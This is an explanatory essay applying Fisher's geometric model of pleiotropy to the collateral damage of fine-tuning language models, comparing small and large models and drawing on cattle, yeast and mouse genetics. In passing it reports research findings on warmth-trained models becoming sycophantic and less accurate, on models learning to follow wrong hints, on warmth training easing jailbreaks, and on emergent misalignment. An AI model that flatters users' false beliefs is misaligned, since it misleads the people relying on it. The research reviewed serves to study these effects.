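# Pleiotropy models and the side effects of fine-tuning across model sizes

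## Pleiotropy, fine-tuning and the terms of the comparison

Pleiotropy occurs when a single mutation changes several traits of an organism. Similarly, when developers train a finished large language model to change one behaviour, other behaviours change with it. This raises the questions of which other behaviours change and whether the side effects are worse in larger or smaller models. Geneticists have had a mathematical account of pleiotropy since 1930, when Ronald Fisher published what is now called Fisher's geometric model. In that model, the harm a mutation is likely to do depends on its size and on how many traits it can affect. The number of traits may make the theory relevant to model size, since a larger model can do more things and so has more that training can damage.

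### A mutation in cattle and a friendlier chatbot

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, and a trait is any measurable property of the organism, such as its weight or the width of its pelvis. Most Belgian Blue cattle are "double-muscled". According to *Welfare of beef cattle*, the main cause is mutation in the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, and the mutation with the largest impact is a small deletion. These cattle also have smaller hearts and lungs and a higher risk of heat stress and lameness. Their calves are so large for the mother's pelvis that about 90% of calvings are planned caesareans.

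*Double Muscling in Cattle* (Fiems, 2012) explains that breeders wanted meat. Muscle was therefore the target trait, and the other changes were side effects. Some of these are welcome, since double-muscled cattle convert feed more efficiently and their meat is mostly more tender. Belgian Blue breeders selected for double muscling, but not all breeders did. *Associations between polymorphisms in the myostatin gene with calving difficulty* describes the pattern as pleiotropy and notes that difficult calving has led breeders to select against these mutations in many breeds, including the Gascon and Marchigiana.

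Geneticists have a general reason to expect this kind of trouble. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* argues that the more traits a mutation affects, the more likely it is to harm at least one. If a mutation had an independent 5% chance of harming each trait it affected, it would harm at least one about 40% of the time if it affected ten traits, and almost always if it affected a hundred.

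In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to sound friendlier. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote each reply in a warmer tone while trying to keep its content, and trained the models on the result. Warmth was the target trait, and factual accuracy fell as a side effect. Wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise on plain questions was 7.43 points, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

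Retraining in itself does not seem to explain the rise in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, terse style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The researchers concede that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

### What happens when a model trains

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers also call these parameters, and measure a model's size by how many it has. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative natural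 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss. At each step an algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in every weight, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

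Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Practical training methods refine this update rule, but the direction of the update still comes from the gradient.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model with a narrower aim. In supervised fine-tuning, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, developers train the model on example answers with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

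Many fine-tuning runs leave the model's original weights unchanged. One method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small addition to them instead. For a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank r, meaning it can act in only r independent directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 trainable numbers.

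How big is a fine-tuning update? One answer is the distance the weights have moved, which mathematicians call the norm of the change. Another looks at outputs and uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

If a model gave two possible next words equal odds before fine-tuning and 90 to 10 odds afterwards, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. The order matters, since the divergence of the old distribution from the new is 0.51. The size of the change in the weights can be a poor guide to the size of the change in the outputs, because a small change to some weights alters the outputs a great deal, while a large change to others barely alters them. Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the new model's outputs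 close to the old one's.

Forgetting means that a model gets worse during later training at something it could do earlier. Researchers often measure it as a rise in loss on the pretraining data. The alignment tax is capability that a model loses because developers trained it to be helpful, honest or harmless. Both terms apply to a model that translates worse after RLHF.

### Matching the terms

| Genetics | Fine-tuning | Where the fit is loose |
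|---|---|---|
| Mutation | A weight update, either one step or the total change over a run | Mutations are random; training computes its updates |
| Trait | A behaviour that an evaluation measures | Evaluations overlap, so independent traits are hard to count |
| Fitness | The score that training improves: lower loss or higher reward | Fitness reflects the whole organism; the score reflects only what the trainer put into it |
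| Population | One model at one moment in training | A population can contain variation; one set of weights contains none |

The largest mismatch is in the top row. Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and selection keeps some and discards the rest. Gradient descent has no such trial stage, since it computes a direction that improves the score and updates the parameters in that direction. Fisher's argument treats all directions as equally likely, and much of the harm it predicts comes from that assumption. A computed update should therefore do far better than a mutation on the target trait.

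It is less clear whether the update is random with respect to all the other traits. A loss that rewards warm replies contains no term for medical accuracy, so one might treat the update as random with respect to medicine, and Fisher's reasoning would still apply to side effects. The warm and cold runs are evidence against taking this too literally. They used the same conversations and training settings, so they probably moved the weights by broadly similar amounts, yet accuracy dropped in one and mostly held up in the other. The direction of the update therefore matters, and a trait that is correlated with the target will move with it. The comparison is closest when researchers deliberately change weights at random, as in the earliest explicit application of Fisher's model to neural networks.

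Fitness also matches its counterpart in fine-tuning less closely than it seems to. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, define fitness as a single number that sums up an individual's survival and reproduction in a given environment, though they warn that biologists use several definitions. A wild cow that could not calve unaided would have very low fitness, however muscular she was. Fine-tuning, by contrast, does not penalize an update that ruins a model's French if the training data contain no French. In this respect, fine-tuning resembles breeding for one trait more than it resembles natural selection.

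A population can be compared to a single model in the regime that Nichol and colleagues describe as strong selection, weak mutation. This regime holds when every mutation affects fitness and Nu ≪ 1/log(Ns/2), where N is the population size, u the mutation rate and s the fitness advantage of a new mutant. Each mutant then either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears, so almost all of the time every individual has the same genotype, and that genotype changes one step at a time. A model changes in much the same way over a series of updates.

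Other writers have matched the terms differently. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats the whole trained model as the organism and all existing models as the population. Reproduction then corresponds to fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or building a successor, and gradient descent within one training run corresponds to an organism's development. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) also places weight training within a lifetime. It treats the weights as the body and the network's input-output behaviour as the phenotype (the full set of an organism's traits).

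Dalla Riva has a point, because nothing reproduces during a training run and so theorems about populations do not automatically apply to it. But Fisher's basic argument requires only a current position, a best position and a step of a given size, not a population, and a fine-tuning run can supply all three.

### The closest precedent

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow from evolutionary biology openly, though their tool is the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes under selection, and not Fisher's model. Their population is the set of a model's possible answers. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, say agreement with the user, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

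ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability. The other term covers changes in a given answer's trait value, and is zero for any trait determined by the text alone. If half of all answers agree with the user, and an update makes those 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1 and agreement rises from 50% to 60%. Agreement can rise this way without being rewarded itself, as long as answers that agree happen to score well.

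Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model of half a billion parameters that learned multiple-choice arithmetic by reinforcement learning. Prompts included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring wrong hints. When they were right half the time, one run in three ended with the model following almost every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. The equation's estimate of the change was within 0.016 of the measured one, on average, in every condition. This agreement is expected, because the equation is an identity and has to hold if the sampling is good. The variation between runs is more informative, since identical rewards and equally reliable hints produced a sycophantic model in some runs and not in others. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation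 accounts for changes after they happen and does not predict them, and they did not compare model sizes on the same task.

Explicit comparisons of this sort are rare. In the 2025 preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher wrote that "optimizing for one desirable trait can compromise others". This would serve as a definition of harmful pleiotropy, but they meant "trait" in its everyday sense. The correspondence in the table is therefore a reconstruction, as is most of its application to particular machine-learning experiments, except where the experimenters drew the comparison themselves.

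### Capability, safety behaviour and values

Fine-tuning can do several kinds of collateral damage, and they need separate tests because one can occur without the others.

The warm models mostly kept the capabilities they had before fine-tuning. They matched the originals on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and on school mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more fragile under fine-tuning. One model's result on one test is weak evidence for that, and the loss of accuracy from warmth training appeared at every size they tried.

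Lost safety behaviour is different because the model can still refuse a dangerous request but stops doing so. The evidence on whether warmth training causes this is conflicting. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into harmful output with a specially built prompt. Both findings could be true if a warm model refuses blunt requests but complies with cleverer ones.

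A model's values have changed if its preferences shift in cases where it could do either of two things and no rule decides between them. "Values" here means a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, is a mild case. When users stated a false belief, models fine-tuned to be warmer had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general, is a severe case.

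A wrong answer to a medical question does not show whether a warm model has lost the knowledge or still has it and is sparing the user's feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second explanation, a changed trade-off between warmth and accuracy, and an experiment in their preprint supports it. They instructed two models to be warm without changing their weights. Errors still rose, though less consistently than after fine-tuning, by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when users stated false beliefs. Because the weights were unchanged, the models could not have lost knowledge, and the link between warmth and inaccuracy must have been present before fine-tuning.

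## Fisher's geometric model and what it predicts for fine-tuning

Fisher's geometric model gives the chance that a random change of a given size makes an organism better adapted. With a little more algebra, it also gives the expected damage to traits other than the target, which is the quantity that matters for fine-tuning.

### A random step in a space of traits

Fisher's geometric model represents an organism with n independently varying traits as a point in a space with n axes, one for each trait. Fitness is highest at the optimum, where every trait has its best value, and falls with distance from it. The organism starts at distance d from the optimum, and a mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction. Because all directions are equally likely, practically every mutation changes every trait at least a little, which geneticists call universal pleiotropy. The traits are idealized,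 in that each axis represents a combination of real traits that varies independently of the others (Tenaillon, 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*).

A mutation helps if it ends closer to the optimum than it began. Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. The new squared distance is

d² − 2dr cos θ + r²

which is smaller than d² when cos θ is greater than r/(2d). If r is a fifth of d, then cos θ has to exceed 0.1, so any mutation within about 84 degrees of the straight line is an improvement. This is easy to satisfy when there are few traits. With one trait, half of all mutations qualify, and with three traits 45% do.

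Getting closer to the optimum with a random step is much harder with many traits, because in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads to the optimum. A step of length 1 consists of movements along each of the n axes, and by Pythagoras the squares of these movements add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical movement along any one axis is about 1/√n. We can rotate the axes so that one points at the optimum, and the movement along that axis is then cos θ. Its typical size is 0.32 with ten traits, 0.1 with a hundred and 0.03 with a thousand, while the value it has to exceed stays at 0.1.

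Multiplying cos θ by √n gives a number that nearly follows the standard normal distribution. In the simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a university reading group, the match was very good from about ten traits upward. The chance that a mutation helps is then

P = 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/(2d)

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For r = 0.2d, the formula gives:

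| Number of traits (n) | x | Chance that the mutation helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.0008 |

Smaller mutations are more likely to help, and as r shrinks toward zero the chance approaches one half for any number of traits. To keep the chance at 16%, x must stay at 1, so a mutation can be 0.63d long with ten traits but only 0.06d long with a thousand. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the general rule that, with many traits, a mutation must be no larger than about d/√n to have a reasonable chance of helping. A mutation of a given size is also less likely to help when it starts closer to the optimum. With a hundred traits, halving d while keeping r the same lowers the chance from 16% to 2%. Pretraining has already optimized a language model heavily, so by this reasoning a random change of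 any substantial size should nearly always make it worse.

In the table, the total size of the mutation is fixed, so each trait changes less when there are more traits. Hwang and colleagues instead fix the typical change per trait, which they say has more empirical support. The total size then grows as √n, and x grows in proportion to n. If r is 0.2d with ten traits, it is 0.63d with a hundred, and the chance of a benefit falls to 0.0008. Comparisons between AI models involve the same choice, since adding equally strong noise to every weight moves a large model further in total than a small one.

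### Which mutations survive

Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds through very small mutations. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, recounts Motoo Kimura's 1983 objection that Fisher had neglected chance. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. If the mutation raises fitness by a small fraction s, its probability of becoming fixed (spreading to the whole population) is about 2s. Chance therefore eliminates about 98% of mutations with a 1% advantage and 99.98% of those with a 0.01% advantage. Because the smallest mutations are the most likely to be beneficial but also the most likely to be lost by chance, mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

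Kimura's result concerns a single mutation, but a population usually needs many to reach an optimum. In 1998 Orr showed that the sizes of the mutations that become fixed on the way to the optimum follow a nearly exponential distribution, with many small mutations and a few large ones. The largest is on average far larger than Fisher's argument implied. In later simulations with 25 traits, Orr varied the size distribution of new mutations and found the same pattern whenever small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance from the optimum.

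Kimura expected medium-sized steps to matter most in adaptation because small beneficial mutations are often lost by chance. Gradient descent applies every update it computes, so his argument does not carry over to fine-tuning. Fisher's argument for small steps might still apply.

In 2000 Orr calculated how fast a population adapts. Following Orr's derivation, *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* shows that each new mutation reduces the distance to the optimum, on average, by about

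2r²M(x)d/n

where M(x) is the average of (y − x)² for a standard normal variable y, counting values of y below x as zero. More traits slow adaptation in three ways. Fewer mutations help. Those that help bring smaller benefits, so chance eliminates more of them. And those that become fixed bring less improvement. Orr called this the cost of complexity, and it is much larger than the fall in the number of helpful mutations. With r = 0.2d, going from ten traits to a hundred cuts the share of helpful mutations by a factor of 2.4 and the speed of adaptation by a factor of about 39.

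These results assume a fixed optimum. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) let the optimum move gradually and found that organisms with more traits then adapt through larger steps, the reverse of the classical result. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has a fixed goal, so the classical version fits it better.

### Side effects that selection lets through

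Blanquart, Achaz and colleagues (2014) show in *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* that mutations favoured by natural selection still commonly have side effects. They consider an organism that is far from the optimum on one trait and perfect on the other n − 1, which would also fairly describe a capable model that needs one behaviour changed. At that distance, fitness depends almost entirely on movement along the trait that needs to change. Selection therefore favours mutations that move the organism a long way in that direction, but it leaves their effects on the other traits as random as in new mutations.

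Suppose a new mutation's squared movement averages 1 on each of n traits. By the formulas of Blanquart and colleagues, selection raises this average to 2 on the target trait among mutations that become fixed, but leaves it at 1 on each of the other n − 1 traits. With a hundred traits, a fixed mutation moves about seven times as far across the other traits combined as it does along the target trait, and it points roughly 82 degrees away from the optimum.

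These side effects can persist. When Matuszewski and colleagues simulated a population that had to follow a moving optimum in one trait, mutations that became fixed often pushed the other trait away from its best value, even though selection favoured keeping it there. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* models a conflict between two optima for a single trait. The undisputed traits also end up away from their best values, and the total distance from the optimum grows roughly as the square root of the number of traits. In both models, selection pulls the other traits back toward their best values. Fine-tuning lacks this pull unless developers add one, such as a KL penalty.

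### Collateral damage from a random step

Suppose every trait except the target is already at its best value. Near a peak, fitness falls roughly with the square of the distance from it, so a change that moves the other traits a total distance u does about ½cu² of harm, where c describes how sharply fitness falls.

A random step moves the target trait as far, on average, as any other trait. Hwang and colleagues note that, in units where the typical movement per trait is 1, the squared movement perpendicular to the line to the optimum averages n − 1, where n is the number of traits. A typical random step that moves the target by one unit therefore moves the other traits by a total of about n − 1 squared units, which is 9 with ten traits and 999 with a thousand.

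Many small steps do less damage than one large step. Suppose k independent steps each move the target by 1/k of a unit. Each step also adds about (n − 1)/k² squared units of sideways movement. These random sideways movements partly cancel, so the net squared movement after k steps is about (n − 1)/k, and a hundred small steps would do roughly a hundredth of the collateral damage of one large step that made the same progress.

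Averaging over many random changes has a similar benefit, which helps explain an odd result in machine learning. Evolution strategies train a model by scoring many randomly perturbed copies of it, then moving the original toward an average of the perturbations, with more weight on those that scored better. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, report that every copy of a language model can be worse than the original while the original still improves from one round to the next. They attribute this to high-dimensional geometry, in which exploring lowers performance but still shows which directions are good.

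Fisher's model behaves the same way. If the logarithm of fitness is −½ times the squared distance to the optimum, a random step of length r changes it by rd cos θ − ½r², where d is the original's distance to the optimum and θ is the angle between the step and the direction to the optimum. The penalty ½r² is the same for every copy, and only cos θ varies. With a thousand traits and r = 0.2d, there is about a 92% chance that none of a hundred copies beats the original. The copies that lose least are still those whose steps point slightly toward the optimum, so comparing scores reveals a useful direction, and averaging the steps cancels much of the sideways movement.

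The formula also shows that if r is fixed, the average harm from a random step is ½r² for any number of traits, even though beneficial steps become rarer as the number of traits grows. If the change per trait is fixed instead, the average harm grows in proportion to n.

### When the step has a direction

Ordinary fine-tuning calculates its updates from a gradient. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, compares such steps with Fisher's mutations. A step that points straight at the optimum helps whenever r is less than 2d. A step longer than 2d overshoots so far that it ends further from the optimum than it started. The number of traits makes no difference. For example, a step with r = 0.2d reduces the distance to 0.8d with either ten traits or a thousand. Ridenhour proves that a step uphill on the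 fitness surface always improves fitness if it is short enough relative to the curvature, which is how sharply the slope changes.

A fine-tuning update follows the gradient of the target's loss, however, and that gradient need not point toward the optimum for anything else. Let Δ be the change in the weights and L the loss on the other traits. For a small update,

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here θ stands for the weights, g is the gradient of L, and H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. If the model is already at an optimum for the other traits, g is zero and the harm is ½ΔᵀHΔ. The Hessian has perpendicular principal directions, each with its own curvature. The harm is half the sum, over these directions, of the curvature times the square of the update's movement in that direction.

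An update with a norm of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a direction of curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 along a direction of curvature 0.01. Neither calculation uses the number of traits, n, so the direction of a directed update, rather than n, can determine how much the loss rises.

Research on forgetting already uses this approximation. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) applies it to networks that learn one task after another, and *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies it to safety and capability tasks in language models. The later paper uses it to derive an upper bound on forgetting. In the notation above, the harm is at most half the largest curvature times the squared norm of the update. The harm reaches this bound only if the whole update lies along the sharpest direction. If the update spreads evenly over all directions,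 the sum of the curvatures should track forgetting more closely than the largest curvature does, according to *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula for the random case. They measure harm to a skill as the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs on that skill's prompts. Their curvature matrix F is called the Fisher information matrix, after the same Ronald Fisher, though it is a separate idea from the geometric model. In a model with N weights, a random update of norm η does an average harm of

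η² Tr(F)/(2N)

where Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures. If a skill depends on only a few sensitive directions, a random update mostly misses them, and it misses them by more as N grows.

Springer and colleagues present this formula as a baseline that real fine-tuning violates, because training on harmless data often damages safety behaviour. They argue that an update may start nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the gradient turns as the weights move and bends the path toward those directions. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, so harm grows at least as fast as its fourth power. With fourth-power growth, doubling the length of a short run would multiply the harm by 16 instead of 4.

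This fourth-power law is a theorem about early training. The experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, examined the direction of fine-tuning updates. Most of the curvature related to safety was in a few directions. With full fine-tuning, updates from most of the datasets that damaged safety overlapped with those directions more than updates from benign datasets did. LoRA updates showed no such clear pattern.

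### The four predictions

Four predictions for fine-tuning follow from this account, though applying results about random mutations to weight updates is an inference.

Fisher's model predicts that harm grows with the square of the update's norm, provided the update grows without changing direction. For small updates, KL divergence is also roughly quadratic in the norm, so harm should grow in direct proportion to KL divergence. The prediction also requires the other traits to be near their best values. Otherwise the gᵀΔ term is not zero and dominates for small updates, and its effect can be good or bad. The cold-trained models that became more accurate cannot have been at an optimum for accuracy beforehand.

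The dimension prediction, which comes from Fisher's formula, is that a random change is more likely to do harm overall when it can affect more traits. Whether the average harm also rises depends on whether we hold the total change or the change per trait fixed. A directed update can be an exception to the prediction, as a step straight toward the optimum is.

Harm per unit of target gain should also rise with n, because each unit of progress comes with n − 1 units of squared sideways movement. This is the target-cost prediction. In the model of Blanquart and colleagues, selection halves the ratio but does not change how it depends on n. Computing a gradient could reduce the ratio far more. The prediction is most likely to hold for traits uncorrelated with the target.

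The model predicts a smaller penalty when changes are modular, meaning that each affects few traits. If a mutation affects only m traits, one of which is the target, each unit of progress comes with side effects whose squared sizes add up to about m − 1. With a thousand traits, that sum is about 9 when m = 10, compared with 999 when a mutation affects every trait. *Sparse Mutation Decompositions* (2023) reports a similar benefit in image-recognition networks, which tolerated stronger random noise when the noise affected fewer dimensions.

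In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) modified Fisher's model in several ways, including adding modularity, where each mutation affects only a subset of traits. They found that the cost of complexity shrank only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that a mutation that affects ten traits out of a thousand usually misses the one that needs to change, so the population has to wait for a mutation that affects it. Tenaillon similarly observes that when there are many traits, few mutations point toward the optimum, however many traits each one affects. Gradient descent does not have to wait for the right mutation, so modularity might help it more than it helps evolution.

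### What n could mean in a language model

Three of the four predictions depend on the number of traits a change can affect. In a language model, that number could be the number of weights, the number of behaviours, the effective dimension or the width of the internal representation, and the choice among them changes the forecast for larger models.

Fisher's formula gives absurd results if n is the number of weights. With a billion weights and r = 0.2d, x is about 3,162, and the chance that a random change helps is effectively zero. The formula assumes that every axis matters equally to fitness, but most weights individually matter very little. *Hyper-ES* (2026), which proposes a more efficient evolution strategy, uses a milder version of this reasoning. It argues that a random perturbation of a large model is nearly perpendicular to any useful direction, so training can move the weights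 a long way while making little progress. This is the target-cost prediction applied to weights, but such movement need not do much harm if most directions have little curvature.

The formula of Springer and colleagues implies the opposite, since for a weight change of fixed norm and a fixed sum of curvatures, more weights mean less harm to a given skill. *Sparse Mutation Decompositions*, by contrast, states that random noise affects a network's behaviour more as networks grow. The two are compatible if the noise has a fixed strength σ per weight. For a network with N weights, the squared norm of the noise is then about Nσ², and the expected harm is σ²Tr(F)/2. This depends on the sum of the curvatures, Tr(F), but not separately on N, so larger networks are harmed more if their curvatures add up to more.

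A random update's squared progress on the target and its harm to other skills both fall as 1/N, where N is the number of weights. N therefore also cancels out of the ratio of harm to squared progress, which depends on the curvatures and on the target's gradient. So for a random update, the raw number of weights is a poor candidate for n.

The number of behaviours is closer to what Fisher meant by n. A larger model can usually do more things, such as write in more languages or solve harder problems, and a change could damage any of them. This reading gives the pessimistic forecast that larger models should suffer more collateral damage in total. The reading is hard to apply because Fisher's n counts only traits that vary independently, and two evaluations may measure almost the same ability.

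Effective dimension deals with this overlap. It is the number of directions in which a change makes an appreciable difference, and Tenaillon gives a formula for it:

nₑ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ combines how much mutations move the organism along one axis with how strongly selection acts there. If all n values are equal, nₑ equals n. If n is 1,000, with ten values at 1 and the other 990 at 0.001, nₑ is about 12. A model with billions of weights could therefore have a small effective dimension, as measurements on language models suggest.

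Effective dimension may not rise with model size. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) evolved small neural networks of 4 to 19 nodes, by random mutation and selection, to reproduce mathematical curves of varying complexity. They estimated n by mutating each evolved network many times and counting the independent ways in which its output varied. They also estimated it from the fitness that populations of different sizes lost to chance. By both measures, n depended more on the difficulty of the curve than on the size of the network, and networks of different sizes reached similar values when evolved on the same curve.

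A high n had both advantages and disadvantages in these networks. Each mutation came to affect fewer traits, which let selection adjust the output more finely, but selection then had more independent traits to maintain. If the result of Le Nagard and colleagues extends to language models, fine-tuning should cause similar side effects in a larger model and a smaller one with the same abilities, and more side effects in a model with more demanding abilities. Whether the result extends is uncertain, because their networks had a single output and learned without gradients.

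Fine-tuning should have smaller side effects in models with wider internal representations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the width, w, is the length of that list. Suppose that each behaviour depends on one direction in this space and that the directions are random. By the same argument that produced √n in Fisher's formula, the typical overlap between two directions is about 1/√w, which is 0.03 for a width of 1,000 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. A change along one behaviour's direction should therefore disturb any other behaviour less in a wider model. Having more dimensions makes an update less likely to point in a harmful direction, just as it makes a random step in Fisher's model less likely to point in the one direction that helps.

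| Reading of n | In a larger model | Forecast for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Rises | Worse by Fisher's formula; milder for a given skill if the update's norm and the sum of curvatures are fixed |
| Number of behaviours | Usually rises | Worse in total |
| Effective dimension | Depends on the tasks | Similar if the abilities are the same |
| Width of the representation | Usually rises | Milder for each behaviour |

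The forecasts based on the number of behaviours and on width can both be correct. If a model has m behaviours in a representation of width w, a change of one unit along one behaviour's direction causes a squared disturbance of about 1/w in each of the others, or (m − 1)/w in total. If a larger model has four times as many behaviours and twice the width, the disturbance to any one behaviour halves, but the total roughly doubles. Researchers who test both models on the same few benchmarks would conclude that the larger one is more robust, even though fine-tuning had disturbed its behaviours more in total.

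## How far real mutations spread: yeast, mice and bacteria

Fisher's geometric model assumes that every mutation affects every trait. The cost of complexity that Orr derived from it also assumes that a mutation's total size doesn't depend on how many traits it affects. By about 2010, geneticists had enough data to check both assumptions. They found that most mutations had detectable effects on only a few traits, and that those affecting more traits were larger in total. Much of the argument since then has been about effects too small to detect.

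### How many traits a gene affects

One way to count a mutation's effects is to cross two strains and look for stretches of chromosome, or loci, whose inheritance correlates with differences in each trait. Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'*, did this for 70 skeletal traits, using mice from lines bred for large or small bodies. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, report 102 loci from this study, which affected 7.8 traits each on average and 30 at most. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, reports 120 loci and a median of six traits per locus.

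Another way is to disable one gene at a time and see what changes. In 2010 Wang, Liao and Zhang brought together data of this kind from yeast, worms and mice, along with a catalogue of what yeast genes do. Zhang summarizes their counts:

| Organism | Traits | Number of traits | Median number a gene affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Shape of the cell | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast | Growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
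| Yeast | Physiological functions in the catalogue | 120 | 1 |
| Nematode worm | Defects in the early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse | Anatomy and physiology | 308 | 6 |

In every case, most genes affected a few traits and a few genes affected many. Human data show the same pattern. Across 558 diseases and other traits, the median gene with any known effect influenced five traits, and two genes influenced 123 each.

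Pleiotropy is restricted when each mutation affects only some of the traits. It is modular when those traits also belong together, as the bones of a limb do. If a gene affects only five unrelated traits, its pleiotropy is restricted but not modular. In 2010 Chevin, Martin and Lenormand built restricted pleiotropy into Fisher's model by letting each gene affect its own subset of traits, and used the model to study why separate populations often adapt through the same genes. Wang and colleagues found pleiotropy that was both restricted and modular in their data. Their network of links between genes and traits was dozens of standard deviations more modular than random networks in which each gene and each trait had the same number of links as in the real one.

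Restricted pleiotropy does not eliminate the cost of complexity. If a typical mutation affects 5% of traits in every species, it still affects more traits in a complex organism than in a simple one. Zhang notes that Orr's formula then predicts a smaller cost.

### How total effect grows with the number of traits

Suppose a mutation affects n traits and changes trait i by Aᵢ. Its total size is T = √(ΣAᵢ²), the length of the step in Fisher's space. Geneticists describe the relation between size and number of traits as

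T = a nᵇ

Orr's assumption of a fixed total effect corresponds to b = 0, and a fixed effect per trait corresponds to b = 0.5. In the mouse data b was above 0.5, so loci that affected more traits also affected each trait more strongly. Zhang reports b = 0.60 for cell shape in yeast and b = 0.72 for a set of traits in thale cress.

We can see why this matters by putting T in place of the mutation size r in Orr's formula for the speed of adaptation. The speed is then proportional to

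n²ᵇ⁻¹ M(x), where x = a nᵇ⁺¹ᐟ²/(2d)

M(x) always shrinks as n rises, because fewer mutations help. The other factor, n²ᵇ⁻¹, shrinks if b is below 0.5, stays constant at 0.5 and grows above it. Above 0.5 the two factors work against each other, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits. With a = 0.002d, the speeds relative to an organism with ten traits are:

| b | 10 traits | 100 traits | 1,000 traits |
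|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues derived this hump in 2010 and concluded that complexity costs much less than Orr had thought and can even help.

The same exponent also means larger side effects. The average harm from a random step near the optimum is proportional to T², and so to n²ᵇ. Going from ten traits to a hundred multiplies that harm by about 16 if b is 0.6, compared with 10 if the effect per trait is fixed. A population can tolerate this because selection discards most of the harmful mutations, but nothing would discard equally harmful random changes to a model's weights.

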